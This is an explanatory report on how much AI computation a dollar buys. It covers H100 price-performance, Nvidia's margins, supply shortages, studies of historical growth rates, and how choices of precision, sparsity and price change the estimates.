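# Compute per dollar for AI hardware: how GPU prices, margins and scarcity affect the estimates

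## What is compute per dollar, and why do AI forecasts need it?

Compute per dollar is the amount of calculation that a dollar buys. AI forecasters use it to convert budgets into computing power by multiplying the amount they expect companies to spend on AI hardware by this figure. Compute per dollar rises when engineers build better chips. It also changes when a chip seller raises or lowers its prices, or when buyers compete for too few chips.

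### Operations, rates and precision

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers written in a computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP measure the size of a computing job, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure the speed of a chip. Manufacturers write "teraFLOPS" for one trillion FLOP/s, which is easy to mistake for an amount of computation.

Most of the arithmetic in an AI model is multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. Chips specialised for this work are called accelerators. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), originally built for drawing images. Others include Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes the tensor core, the circuit that does most of the multiplying in Nvidia's chips. The first version,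 from 2017, multiplied two 4-by-4 matrices and added a third in one tick of the chip's clock. That takes 64 multiply-and-add steps, and each step counts as two operations, so a single core performed 128 FLOP per tick. An H100, the example used below, has 528 tensor cores of a later and larger design.

Precision is the number of bits that a chip uses to store each number. Using fewer bits makes the numbers coarser, but it saves memory and increases speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that halving the bits usually doubles the speed. A speed in FLOP/s is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the precision. To compare chips across precisions, Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI and its hardware, multiplies peak operations per second by the bits per number, which gives a rate in bit-operations per second.

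### The H100 as a reference chip

Nvidia's H100 first shipped in late 2022 and made up most of the company's AI chip sales in 2023 and 2024. Nvidia lists its 16-bit speed as 1,979 teraFLOPS. A footnote in Nvidia's datasheet explains that this rate assumes sparsity and that the rate without it is half as high. Sparsity is a shortcut for matrices in which at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero, so that the chip can skip them. For ordinary, "dense" matrices the H100's peak is about 989 trillion operations per second. (The number 989 also appears on Nvidia's specification page beside a 32-bit format, where it is the sparse rate.)

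Workloads rarely reach a chip's peak speed, partly because memory often can't supply data fast enough. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second at its peak but can read only 3.35 trillion bytes per second from the memory beside it, so it has to perform about 295 operations per byte read to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. Chips that work together also wait for data from one another. Utilisation is the share of peak FLOP/s that a real workload achieves. At the 40% utilisation assumed in the examples below, an H100 performs about 396 trillion operations per second.

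Epoch AI uses a price of $26,000 for 2025, down from $30,000 for 2023. This covers the module with the chip and its memory, but not the server.

### Price-performance and FLOP per dollar

Price-performance is peak speed divided by purchase price:

price-performance = 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s ÷ $26,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar

Each dollar spent on an H100 thus buys a capacity of 38 billion operations per second for as long as the chip lasts. In Epoch AI's precision-neutral unit, this is about 6.1 × 10^11 bit-operations per second per dollar. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts the same kind of ratio at 32-bit precision, adjusted for inflation. The chart leaves out electricity, cooling and buildings because it counts only the purchase price.

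FLOP per dollar is the total number of operations obtained for each dollar of rent or of ownership cost. Someone who rents a chip can compute it directly:

FLOP per dollar = peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600 seconds ÷ price per hour

At an assumed rent of $2.50 an hour and 40% utilisation, an H100 delivers about 5.7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. For an owner, the calculation can start from price-performance:

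FLOP per dollar = price-performance × utilisation × seconds of use × (purchase price ÷ total cost of ownership)

Four years of continuous use is about 1.26 × 10^8 seconds. If the chip were the owner's only expense, the last factor would be 1 and the owner would get 1.9 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, more than three times what the renter gets. If the server, building, power and finance together cost as much as the chip, the last factor is one half and the result falls to just under 10^18. The rental company's profit and the hours when no one rents the chip account for part of the remaining gap between owner and renter.

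Two forecasts that agree on price-performance can still differ severalfold on FLOP per dollar, because the conversion is sensitive to assumptions unrelated to the chip's design. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's AI chips typically last three to six years, and the choice of lifespan within that range could alone change the result by up to a factor of two.

### The parts of an accelerator and the chain of sellers

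An accelerator is a package of several components from different factories. The processor die at the centre of the H100 is a piece of silicon of 814 square millimetres with 80 billion transistors, according to Nvidia (2022). Five stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the die hold 80 gigabytes and feed data to it. Advanced packaging joins the die and memory into one module. The usual process, called CoWoS, places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring dense enough to carry data between them at the required speed.

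Few companies can make these components. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, fabricates the dies and does the packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the memory. Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63% of component spending across the AI chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon at the end of 2025. Packaging made up 15%, and the dies, which perform the calculations, made up 13%.

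Nvidia designs the chip, pays these suppliers and sells the result. It has more than 90% of data-centre GPU sales, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro build many of the chips into servers. Epoch AI cites one estimate that a complete server with eight H100s sold for about 38% more than the eight GPUs alone. Cloud companies install the servers in data centres and rent them out by the hour. AI developers are at the end of the chain, and many of them both rent and own servers, while others do only one.

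Google, by contrast, does the high-level design of its TPU, and Broadcom, another chip company, completes the physical design and orders the chips from TSMC. Google pays Broadcom for the chips and uses most of them itself or rents them to cloud customers.

### Which price?

Each link in these chains has its own price, and a compute-per-dollar figure depends on which one stands in the denominator.

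The list price is the one a seller publishes. Nvidia has largely stopped publishing list prices for its leading AI products. Epoch AI suggests the last may have been $199,000 for an eight-chip A100 server in 2020. Resellers still advertise asking prices. Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index* reports a median of $324,438 for a new server with eight H100s, or $40,555 per GPU. The per-GPU figure is far above $26,000, partly because it includes the rest of the server and partly because buyers may not pay the asking price.

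The transaction price is what a buyer actually paid, and outsiders have to infer it. The best evidence for the H100 comes from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation outside China for $100 billion. That is an average of $25,000 each, though both numbers look rounded and the sales include the H200, a version with more memory. Epoch AI's estimate from Nvidia's reported revenue is closer to $30,000. Epoch AI gives a range of $22,000 to $30,000 for 2025, which puts the H100's price-performance between 33 and 45 billion FLOP/s per dollar. The reference value of 38 billion is a reasonable middle, but its second digit is unreliable.

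Production cost is what the chip's designer pays suppliers to make one finished accelerator. Epoch AI counts the die, memory, packaging, small parts and assembly, plus the die and memory lost when a finished package fails its test. It excludes research, software and networking equipment.

Procurement cost is what a company that designs its own chips pays its manufacturing partners. Epoch AI estimates that Google pays about $4,100 for a TPU v6e, which costs Broadcom $1,600 to $1,900. The rental price is the charge for using one accelerator for one hour in someone else's data centre.

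Gross margin connects cost to price. It is the share of the selling price left after production cost:

gross margin = (price − production cost) ÷ price

Rearranged, this gives the formula that analysts use to estimate a price from a parts list, or a margin from a price:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

A chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500 at a margin of 60%, $4,000 at 75%, $5,000 at 80% and $10,000 at 90%. Because the price is the production cost divided by one minus the margin, a small change in margin affects the price more when the margin is already high. Going from 75% to 80% raises the price by a quarter. A fixed margin also multiplies any added production cost. The H200's extra memory adds roughly $1,000 to production cost, which Epoch AI estimates adds about $4,000 to the price at a margin of 75%. Margins this high are realistic for Nvidia. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's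 B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the margin on the B200, a successor to the H100, at about 80%.

### From spending to compute

Forecasts rest on a simple identity:

compute = spending × FLOP per dollar

A billion dollars of rent at 5.7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar buys 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP. A billion dollars spent on chips at the reference price buys about 38,000 H100s, with a combined peak of 3.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s, if the buyer pays for servers and buildings separately. The growth factors for spending and FLOP per dollar multiply, so if spending doubles in a year and FLOP per dollar rises by half, compute triples. That rise is close to the 49% annual growth in price-performance that Epoch AI measures for the period since 2023.

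Compute equals spending times FLOP per dollar by definition, so a forecast built on this identity can only be as good as its estimates of the two factors. Estimating them separately is useful because they seem to have different causes. Spending depends on revenue and investors' patience, while FLOP per dollar looks like a property of technology that can be extrapolated from past progress in chips.

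That appearance is misleading, as the margin formula makes plain. Substituting it into the definition of price-performance gives:

price-performance = (peak FLOP/s ÷ production cost) × (1 − gross margin)

Engineering mainly affects the first factor. The second reflects Nvidia's market power, which SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, has called "supreme pricing power". At a margin of 80%, the buyer gets one fifth of the compute per dollar they would get if the chip sold at production cost. The first factor also depends partly on market conditions, since production cost includes the profits of TSMC and the memory makers, which can rise when their products are in short supply.

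A chip's performance per dollar can rise without any change to the chip. Between 2023 and 2025 the H100's reference price fell from $30,000 to $26,000 while its specification stayed the same. This raised its performance per dollar by 15%, or by about a quarter after Epoch AI's adjustment for inflation. Pricing also affects comparisons between companies. In the same data, Google's TPU v6e offers almost six times the H100's performance per dollar, but Epoch AI uses Google's procurement cost for the TPU and Nvidia's selling price for the H100, and it acknowledges that this favors the TPU.

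The identity also works only if the buyer can get the chips at the stated price, which a shortage can prevent. H100s were reportedly in widespread shortage in 2023. Packaging capacity was tight in late 2024 and early 2025, then memory ran short, and in May 2026 Epoch AI described all three large memory suppliers as effectively sold out. In such a market, extra spending may raise prices or get one buyer's chips delivered sooner without adding much to the world's computing power.

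A company planning to spend a billion dollars on AI hardware next year needs to know the price it will pay, including the seller's margin. Someone estimating what the same computation will cost in ten years also has to judge whether today's margins and shortages will last.

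## How fast has compute per dollar improved?

Recent estimates of annual growth in AI chip price-performance range from 30% to 49%. At 30%, the computing capacity a dollar buys doubles every 2.6 years, and at 49% it doubles every 1.7 years. After ten years, a dollar buys 14 times as much at the lower rate and 54 times as much at the higher one. Researchers disagree mainly about which chips to include, how much weight to give each, and which price to use.

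### Fitting a trend

Price-performance tends to grow by a similar percentage each year, so researchers describe it with an exponential curve:

price-performance = α × e^(β × t)

Here t is the time in years, α is the level at the start and β sets the speed of growth. Taking the natural logarithm of both sides turns the curve into a straight line:

ln(price-performance) = ln α + β × t

Researchers plot the logarithm for each chip against its release date and find the line that makes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points as small as possible. The slope of that line is β, and it converts into the figures that the studies report:

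annual growth = e^β − 1

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ β

tenfold time = ln 10 ÷ β

A slope of 0.40, for example, means growth of 49% a year, a doubling every 1.7 years and a tenfold gain every 5.8 years.

Logarithms also make it easy to separate speed from price, because the logarithm of a ratio is the difference of the logarithms. For any fixed set of chips, the slope for price-performance therefore equals the slope for performance minus the slope for price. If chips get 60% faster and 20% more expensive each year, price-performance grows by 1.60 ÷ 1.20 − 1, or 33% a year.

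Most studies report an uncertainty interval for the slope. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate theirs from the scatter of the points around the line. Epoch AI uses bootstrap resampling, which means drawing many random samples from its data points, fitting a line to each and measuring how much the slopes vary. Neither interval accounts for errors that all the points share or shows whether the trend will continue.

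### The record before GPUs

Nordhaus (2007), *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, compared 253 devices, from mechanical calculators to microprocessors. No single test suits all of them, so he linked several: for early machines, the time needed to add two numbers; for mid-century computers, a formula that also accounted for memory; and for modern ones, standard test programs. On his scale, a person who needs 7 seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them has a computing power of one. Performance has improved by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion since manual calculation, depending on the standard used.

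Nearly all of this improvement came after the Second World War began. In *The Progress of Computing* (2001), an earlier version of the study, Nordhaus estimated that efficiency rose perhaps tenfold in the century before the war. From 1940 on, an inflation-adjusted dollar bought 55% more computation each year on average, but the rate was below 30% in the 1960s and 1970s and about 80% after 1980.

Nordhaus's unit is closer to FLOP per dollar than to price-performance, because he turned each purchase price into an hourly cost. He assumed 10% interest, 10% depreciation and 2,000 hours of use a year, so a $10,000 computer costs roughly $2,000 a year, or $1 an hour. He used the same assumptions for every computer, so they affect the level of the series but not its slope.

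AI Impacts, a research group that gathers evidence for AI forecasts, compared Nordhaus's series with three others in *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015). It concluded that computing power per dollar had grown about tenfold every four years, or 78% a year, for a quarter of a century. The agreement among the sources is only limited evidence for this rate, because they overlap and one is unreliable. Much of Nordhaus's data came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, as did much of the data that Muehlhauser and Rieber extended to 2014. Another source was a Wikipedia table that AI Impacts itself called dubious.

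Several of the series also counted instructions, the general steps of a computer program, rather than the floating-point operations (FLOP) that AI forecasts need. Sandberg and Bostrom found that instructions per second per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years, while FLOP/s per dollar took 7.7 years to grow as much. Tenfold growth in four years is therefore a fast estimate even for the period it covers.

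Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, continued the record to 2022 for central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run ordinary computers. They matched scores on industry-standard tests with release prices and adjusted the prices for inflation. They fitted a line that could change its slope in 2005 and again in 2015:

log(price per unit of performance) = b0 + b1 × t + b2 × (years since 2005) + b3 × (years since 2015)

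The last two terms are zero before their starting dates, so the slope is b1 before 2005, b1 + b2 from 2005 to 2015, and b1 + b2 + b3 after that. Coyle and Hampton found that the price of computation kept falling quickly until the mid-2010s, then fell more slowly. The date of the slowdown is approximate because they chose in advance the two years when the slope could change. They picked 2005 because smaller transistors had stopped bringing proportional savings in power at about that time, and 2015 to space the points evenly.

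### Graphics processors up to 2021

By 2017 GPUs were much cheaper per operation than CPUs, and AI Impacts examined them separately. It took launch prices and peak 32-bit speeds for Nvidia and AMD GPUs, and for Intel's Xeon Phi processors, mostly from Wikipedia. Compute per dollar on the cheapest hardware had grown tenfold every 10 to 16 years, or 15% to 26% a year. That was far below the long-run rate, though AI Impacts saw no sign of further slowing between 2011 and 2017.

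AI Impacts checked this result against Passmark, a website that publishes GPU test scores and current prices. It built a price history from old copies of Passmark's list of best-value GPUs. To avoid distortion from unusual prices, it followed the chip at the 95th percentile of the top 50 instead of the cheapest one. Performance per dollar doubled every 3.7 years, or grew tenfold every 12 years, which is within the range estimated from launch prices. AI Impacts warned that it had looked for mistakes whenever a result seemed unbelievable, so the mistakes it missed would probably favour believable results.

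Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu used a much larger sample in their 2022 study for Epoch AI. They merged two existing datasets to cover 470 GPUs that Nvidia, AMD and Intel released between 2006 and 2021, and measured speed at 32-bit precision. Price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years. The doubling time was 2.07 years among 26 GPUs that researchers had used to train well-known machine-learning models, and 2.95 years among the GPUs with the best price-performance in each month.

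Hobbhahn and Besiroglu trusted their estimate for all GPUs more than the faster one for machine-learning GPUs. The machine-learning GPUs in their data were middling value in the early years and among the best value later. When laboratories learn to choose better-value chips, their compute per dollar rises faster than that of the chips on the market. The small machine-learning sample also left a wide interval for the doubling time, 1.54 to 3.13 years, and the 2.46 years estimated for all GPUs is well within it.

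The best-value series helps explain why AI Impacts found such slow growth, because AI Impacts also followed the cheapest hardware instead of the whole market. Compute per dollar in the series doubles every 2.95 years, or grows tenfold every 9.8 years, slightly faster than AI Impacts' range of 10 to 16 years. Most of the remaining difference could come from AI Impacts' smaller sample and the different years covered.

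### Estimates since 2024

Epoch AI estimated that the performance per dollar of leading data-centre GPUs improves by around 30% each year (Rahman, 2024). It divided the inflation-adjusted launch price of a complete eight-GPU Nvidia server by eight, so the price per GPU includes the surrounding equipment. Including this equipment lowers the estimated performance per dollar, but it changes the trend only if the equipment's share of the total cost changes.

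Del Sozzo and colleagues studied only Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, from the first in 2007 to the B300 of 2025. They collected 102 models and found launch prices for 68 of them. For dense matrices, performance per dollar grew by 40.8% a year at 16-bit precision and by 31.3% a year at 32-bit precision.

The same authors also analysed the 18 chips that led Nvidia's range in successive years. Their 16-bit speed grew by 68.7% a year, while their launch prices grew by 22.7% a year, or fortyfold over 18 years. Performance per dollar therefore grew by about 38% a year (1.687 divided by 1.227). Across all data-centre GPUs with known prices, launch prices rose by 14.8% a year. A higher price can reflect a larger chip with more memory or a higher margin, and launch prices alone don't separate the two.

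Epoch AI's 2026 series starts from the chips that companies bought. It covers 24 types of accelerator from the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025. For each quarter, Epoch AI adds up the peak performance of all the chips sold and divides it by everything that buyers spent on them:

average price-performance = sum of (performance × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

Each chip's price-performance counts in proportion to its share of spending. The fitted growth rate is 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard of its main estimates, gives the same rate.

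The table below compares these results. Where a study reports only a growth rate, a doubling time or a tenfold time, the other two are calculated from it using the formulas above.

| Study | Hardware and period | Price | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, 2001 | Computing devices since 1940 | Hourly cost, constant dollars | 55% (about 80% after 1980) | 1.6 years (1.2) |
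| AI Impacts, 2015 | Review of four series, about 1990–2015 | Varies by source | 78% | 1.2 years |
| AI Impacts, 2017 | Cheapest GPUs and similar chips, to 2017 | Launch | 15–26% | 3.0–4.8 years |
| AI Impacts, 2017 | Best-value GPUs on Passmark, to 2017 | Current market | 21% | 3.7 years |
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | Listed, apparently nominal | 33% | 2.46 years |
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, 2022 | 26 GPUs used in machine learning | Listed, apparently nominal | 40% | 2.07 years |
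| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, 2022 | Best-value GPU each month | Listed, apparently nominal | 26% | 2.95 years |
| Rahman, 2024 | Leading data-centre GPUs | Launch, with server, constant dollars | 30% | 2.6 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | 68 Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | Launch, nominal | 41% at 16 bits, 31% at 32 bits | 2.0 and 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | 18 top Nvidia GPUs, 2007–2025 | Launch, nominal | 38% at 16 bits | 2.2 years |
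| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 accelerators weighted by spending, 2023–2025 | Estimated purchase price, constant dollars | 49% | 1.7 years |

### Chips on sale and chips bought

A line fitted through a list of chips gives every model the same weight, regardless of how many were sold. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise Epoch AI's earlier work on these grounds because its 170 devices included many that few AI companies used. To address this, they kept only Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, but an obscure model in that group still counts as much as the H100.

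Weighting chips by spending solves this problem by keeping the average close to what the typical dollar bought. Google's TPU v6e has better price-performance than the H100, but it received less than 3% of spending in Epoch AI's data for the last quarter of 2025, while Nvidia's GB300 received 53%. An unweighted list would treat the TPU v6e and the GB300 alike.

Anything that changes what people buy, including government policy, also affects the weighted series. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with American limits on exports to China, and its price-performance is about a third of the H100's. The H20 accounted for 11% of spending in the first quarter of 2025 but no longer appeared in the data by the fourth quarter. Without it, the weighted average for the first quarter would have been about 9% higher, and growth over the rest of the year would have been correspondingly lower.

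The choice of sample matters less than this dispute might suggest. At 32 bits, compute per dollar grew by 33% a year in Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's broad sample and by 31% in Del Sozzo and colleagues' narrow one. Del Sozzo and colleagues also discuss work by Baily and colleagues, who included laptop and desktop GPUs and found that the price of a unit of 32-bit speed fell by about 24% a year. At that rate, a dollar buys 1 ÷ 0.76, or about 1.32, times as much each year as the year before, which is growth of 32%. (Baily and colleagues' separate rates for speed and price imply slower growth, nearer 24%.) Del Sozzo and colleagues' higher rate of 41% is for 16 bits, where they include the speed of the tensor cores.

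### Top chips and all chips

"Top" has different meanings in these studies. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu selected the GPUs with the most performance per dollar, while Del Sozzo and colleagues selected those with the most performance at any price. Performance per dollar grew more slowly for the top chips in both studies, by about six percentage points in the 2022 study and two to three points in the 2026 one.

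Nvidia's fastest chips have improved a little less per dollar than the whole range because their prices rose faster. Their 16-bit speed grew about six percentage points a year faster than the range's, but their prices grew about eight points faster. A company may still be right to always buy the fastest chip available, since fewer, faster chips need fewer connections among them, a benefit the compute-per-dollar figures don't include.

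### Launch prices and later prices

Most of the studies use each chip's launch price, which keeps the series consistent but misses later discounts and markups. If every chip lost value at the same pace after launch, a series based on later prices would show higher compute per dollar but the same rate of improvement. The two AI Impacts estimates for 2017 fit that pattern, since launch prices and current prices gave similar rates.

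The H100 is the only chip whose price Epoch AI changes from year to year in its series. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the second quarter of 2024, the H100's falling real price raised its price-performance by about 9% a year, while the average for all chips rose by about 6% a year. The modest progress over those 18 months therefore came more from the H100's falling real price than from new chips. Rental prices, which can change from month to month, form a separate record.

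Because Nvidia publishes so few prices, Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave a third of their chips out of the per-dollar results. This could bias the trend if the chips without prices differ from the rest. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu tested for this by fitting the trend in speed alone to 1,848 GPUs, with or without known prices, and got almost the same slope as for the 470 with known prices. This suggests that leaving out GPUs without prices has little effect on the speed trend, but it doesn't show whether the missing prices followed the same trend as the known ones.

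### Nominal and constant dollars

A nominal price is the number of dollars the buyer paid at the time. Converting old prices into constant dollars makes old chips look more expensive, so it raises the growth rate by roughly the rate of inflation. Epoch AI's estimate is 49% in constant dollars and 45% in nominal dollars. Del Sozzo and colleagues' estimate of 41% is nominal, so comparing nominal figures narrows the gap between the two estimates from eight percentage points to four.

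The researchers also use different inflation indexes. Epoch AI's 2026 series uses American consumer prices, Coyle and Hampton use an index of prices across the whole economy, and Epoch AI's 2024 estimate uses a producer price index for the data industry. Our World in Data says it uses consumer prices because no good index exists for AI goods and services, and consumer prices at least show what else the money could have bought. Any broad index will give a similar result, because general prices rise by a few percent a year while price-performance rises by tens of percent. An index of computer prices would be a poor choice because it falls as hardware improves, so adjusting for it would cancel some of the progress that researchers want to measure.

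### Short windows

Epoch AI's series covers only 12 quarters, and the switch to Nvidia's Blackwell generation dominates it. Blackwell, which includes the GB200 and GB300, went from no recorded sales in the third quarter of 2024 to 79% of spending at the end of 2025. Average price-performance was almost flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled each year. Chips bought in 2025 offered 91% more compute per dollar than those bought in 2024, which offered 23% more than those bought in 2023. By the last quarter of 2025 most buyers had switched, and the average rose less than 3% from the previous quarter.

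A straight line fits such a path poorly. The average grew from 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second per dollar in the first quarter to 1.4 × 10^12 in the last, or 40% a year. The fitted line gives 49% because the flat stretch at the beginning and the high values at the end make it steeper. Epoch AI's interval of 36% to 66% doesn't fully reflect this problem, because resampling the same 12 quarters can't show what the slope would be over a period with several changes of product.

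Performance per dollar improves much more in some GPU generations than in others. At 2023 prices, the H100 offered only 27% more performance per dollar than the A100, which Nvidia had released two years earlier. The GB300 offers 2.3 times as much as the H100 did at its 2025 price. A three-year window around the H100's release would probably have given a much lower rate of improvement than the window around Blackwell's.

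One longer comparison supports the higher figure. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as Nvidia's P100 of 2016, because it has roughly 200 times the performance at 5.5 times the price in constant dollars. That is also an improvement of 49% a year over nine years. But this compares only two chips, and the GB300's performance figure includes fast 4-bit arithmetic, which the P100 lacked.

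For 16-bit work, the 41% annual rate that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured over 18 years is a better starting point for a long projection, since it averages over many generations. If inflation averaged 2.5%, the rate would be about 44% in constant dollars. The 49% rate better describes what AI companies have recently got for their money. Sustaining it would require a gain as large as that from the H100 to the GB300 about every two years. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that even the rates they measured will last, because much recent progress came from lower precision and from joining several dies in one package, both of which they expect to bring diminishing returns.

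## Which operations should be counted?

A manufacturer can truthfully give several speeds for the same chip, and which one is used can affect compute per dollar more than the price does. Nvidia's specifications for the H100 list speeds from tens of trillions of operations per second to 3,958 trillion. Dividing the chip's peak speeds by the same $26,000 price gives the following results.

| Precision | Circuit | Dense peak (trillion per second) | Billion FLOP/s per dollar | Peak with sparsity (trillion per second) | Billion FLOP/s per dollar |
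|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | Ordinary cores | 67 | 2.6 | – | – |
| 32-bit (TF32) | Tensor cores | 495 | 19 | 989 | 38 |
| 16-bit | Ordinary cores | 134 | 5.1 | – | – |
| 16-bit | Tensor cores | 989 | 38 | 1,979 | 76 |
| 8-bit | Tensor cores | 1,979 | 76 | 3,958 | 152 |

The highest figure is 59 times the lowest. By comparison, the plausible range of H100 prices in 2025, from $22,000 to $30,000, changes compute per dollar by 36%. Selling the chip at production cost instead of at a 75% margin would quadruple compute per dollar, and so would counting sparse 8-bit operations instead of dense 16-bit ones.

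Published series use different rows. Our World in Data counts 32-bit operations and warns that real performance may be higher, because modern training typically uses lower precision. At the ordinary 32-bit rate, an H100 provides about one fifteenth of the 38 billion FLOP/s per dollar used as the reference value above.

### Tensor cores

An H100 has 16,896 ordinary 32-bit cores, and each completes one multiply-and-add step per tick of the clock. Each of its 528 tensor cores completes 512 such steps at 16 bits, or 1,024 operations. *Peak FLOPS*, a technical note on how vendors arrive at their ratings, derives the chip's 16-bit peak from these numbers and a clock speed of 1.83 billion ticks per second:

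528 × 1,024 × 1.83 × 10^9 ≈ 989 × 10^12 operations per second

Tensor cores are fast because they specialise in matrix multiplication. A single instruction starts a large block of arithmetic, so the chip uses less time and energy organising the work. Programs that don't multiply matrices can't use tensor cores and run at the lower rates in the table. Most of the computation in AI models is matrix multiplication, so the tensor-core rate is the better one for AI forecasts.

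The tensor core also causes a jump in the historical record. Nvidia added 16-bit hardware in 2016 and tensor cores in 2017, and Del Sozzo and colleagues find that together they raised 16-bit speed about tenfold. Chip designers can't repeat the gain from introducing tensor cores, though they can keep enlarging them.

### Why chips rarely reach the sparse rate

The shortcut behind the sparse rates is called 2:4 sparsity, because two of every four numbers in one of the matrices must be zero. The chip stores the remaining two with a small index of their positions, which it uses to pick the matching entries from the other matrix and skip the rest. The multiplication takes half as many steps, but as *Peak FLOPS* points out, the chip does no more arithmetic than before.

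Trained models don't normally have this pattern, so developers create it by deleting half the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Qin (2026), in *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?*, compared this method with quantization, which rounds the numbers to a narrower format. The tests used two language models with 8 billion parameters and three generations of Nvidia GPUs. Sparse 16-bit and dense 8-bit arithmetic have the same theoretical speed, but on the H100, sparse 16-bit multiplication ran at only 74% of the speed of dense 8-bit multiplication. Its errors were five to sixteen times as large across the two models.

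Sparsity is more useful when a chip doesn't support a narrower number format. Adding it to 8-bit arithmetic made the H100's matrix multiplications about 1.4 times as fast in Qin's tests. In a complete system, a sparse model processed prompts 27% faster than a dense one and was about as accurate on a school mathematics test. That model had been retrained after some of its weights were deleted. Without retraining, the sparse models were unusable, and in Qin's own short retraining runs, models regained the ability to predict text long before the ability to reason.

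The gain from sparsity also depends on the size of the matrices. *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reported nearly double the speed for large multiplications on the A100. *SpenseGPT* (2026) reported speeds up to double on a B200 when the chip processed many inputs together, but with few inputs the sparse version was sometimes slower than the dense one. In *Mind the Approximation* (2026), a sparse image model ran at 0.8 times the dense speed on an A100 and half the dense speed on an H100. Qin's figure of 1.4 is therefore a more realistic estimate than 2 for models of that size, though the gain can be higher.

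Sparsity is also harder to use in training. The zeros have to lie along the direction in which the chip adds up its products. *Compression Trinity* (2026) explains that they do when the model makes a prediction, but the calculation that corrects the weights afterwards uses the same matrix with its rows and columns exchanged, so the zeros no longer line up. Few developers seem to find sparsity worth the trouble. Qin reports that the maintainers of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, removed support for sparsity in 2026 because few people used it.

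Including sparsity raises the growth rate as well as the level. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that 16-bit performance per dollar grew by 50% a year with sparsity and 41% without it. The extra nine percentage points come from a one-time doubling that Nvidia introduced in 2020, so a forecaster shouldn't extrapolate them.

### Huang's law

Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive, is the observation that the AI performance of a single GPU has grown about a thousandfold in a decade. *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article by Merritt on Nvidia's blog, reports how the company's chief scientist, Bill Dally, accounted for the gain. Dally's chart, in Nvidia's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), starts with a 2012 chip that performed 3.94 trillion operations per second with 32-bit numbers and ends with the H100 at 4,000 trillion, its sparse 8-bit rate. A later version of the chart, from the National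 Academies, an American scientific advisory body, adds the B200 at 20,000 trillion with 4-bit numbers.

| Source of the gain | To the H100, 10 years | To the B200, 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower or simpler number formats | 16× | 32× |
| More complex instructions, including tensor cores | 12.5× | 12.5× |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5× | 3× |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× |
| More silicon per chip | – | 2× |
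| Product | 1,000× | 4,800× |

Number formats were the largest source of improvement. A thousandfold gain in ten years means speed doubled each year. Without the gain from formats, the improvement is 62.5-fold, or 51% a year. Without sparsity as well, it is about 31-fold, or 41% a year. These rates are for speed alone and don't account for the rise in the chips' prices.

The additional gain in the later chart came mostly from halving the number of bits again and using two dies instead of one. The second die adds to production cost, so it raises performance per dollar much less than performance per chip.

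Del Sozzo and colleagues object to Huang's law because it combines different precisions. They examine a version that Nvidia presented in 2024, which compares 19 trillion operations per second at 16 bits in 2016 with 20,000 trillion at 4 bits with sparsity in 2024. This implies growth of 138% a year. If each halving of the bits doubles the speed, the 2024 figure, for the B200, is equivalent to 2,500 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, and growth falls to about 84% a year. Their own sample, which covers more chips and a longer period, gives even lower rates.

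They also argue that the gain from narrower formats can't continue, for physical and functional reasons. The arithmetic supports them. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more are possible before each number has a single bit. Each halving usually doubles speed, so the remaining gain would be fourfold even if models worked with one-bit numbers. Dally is more optimistic and expects further progress from simpler number formats and more sparsity. Both could be right for the next few years, but a projection over decades can't include a 16-fold gain from formats every decade.

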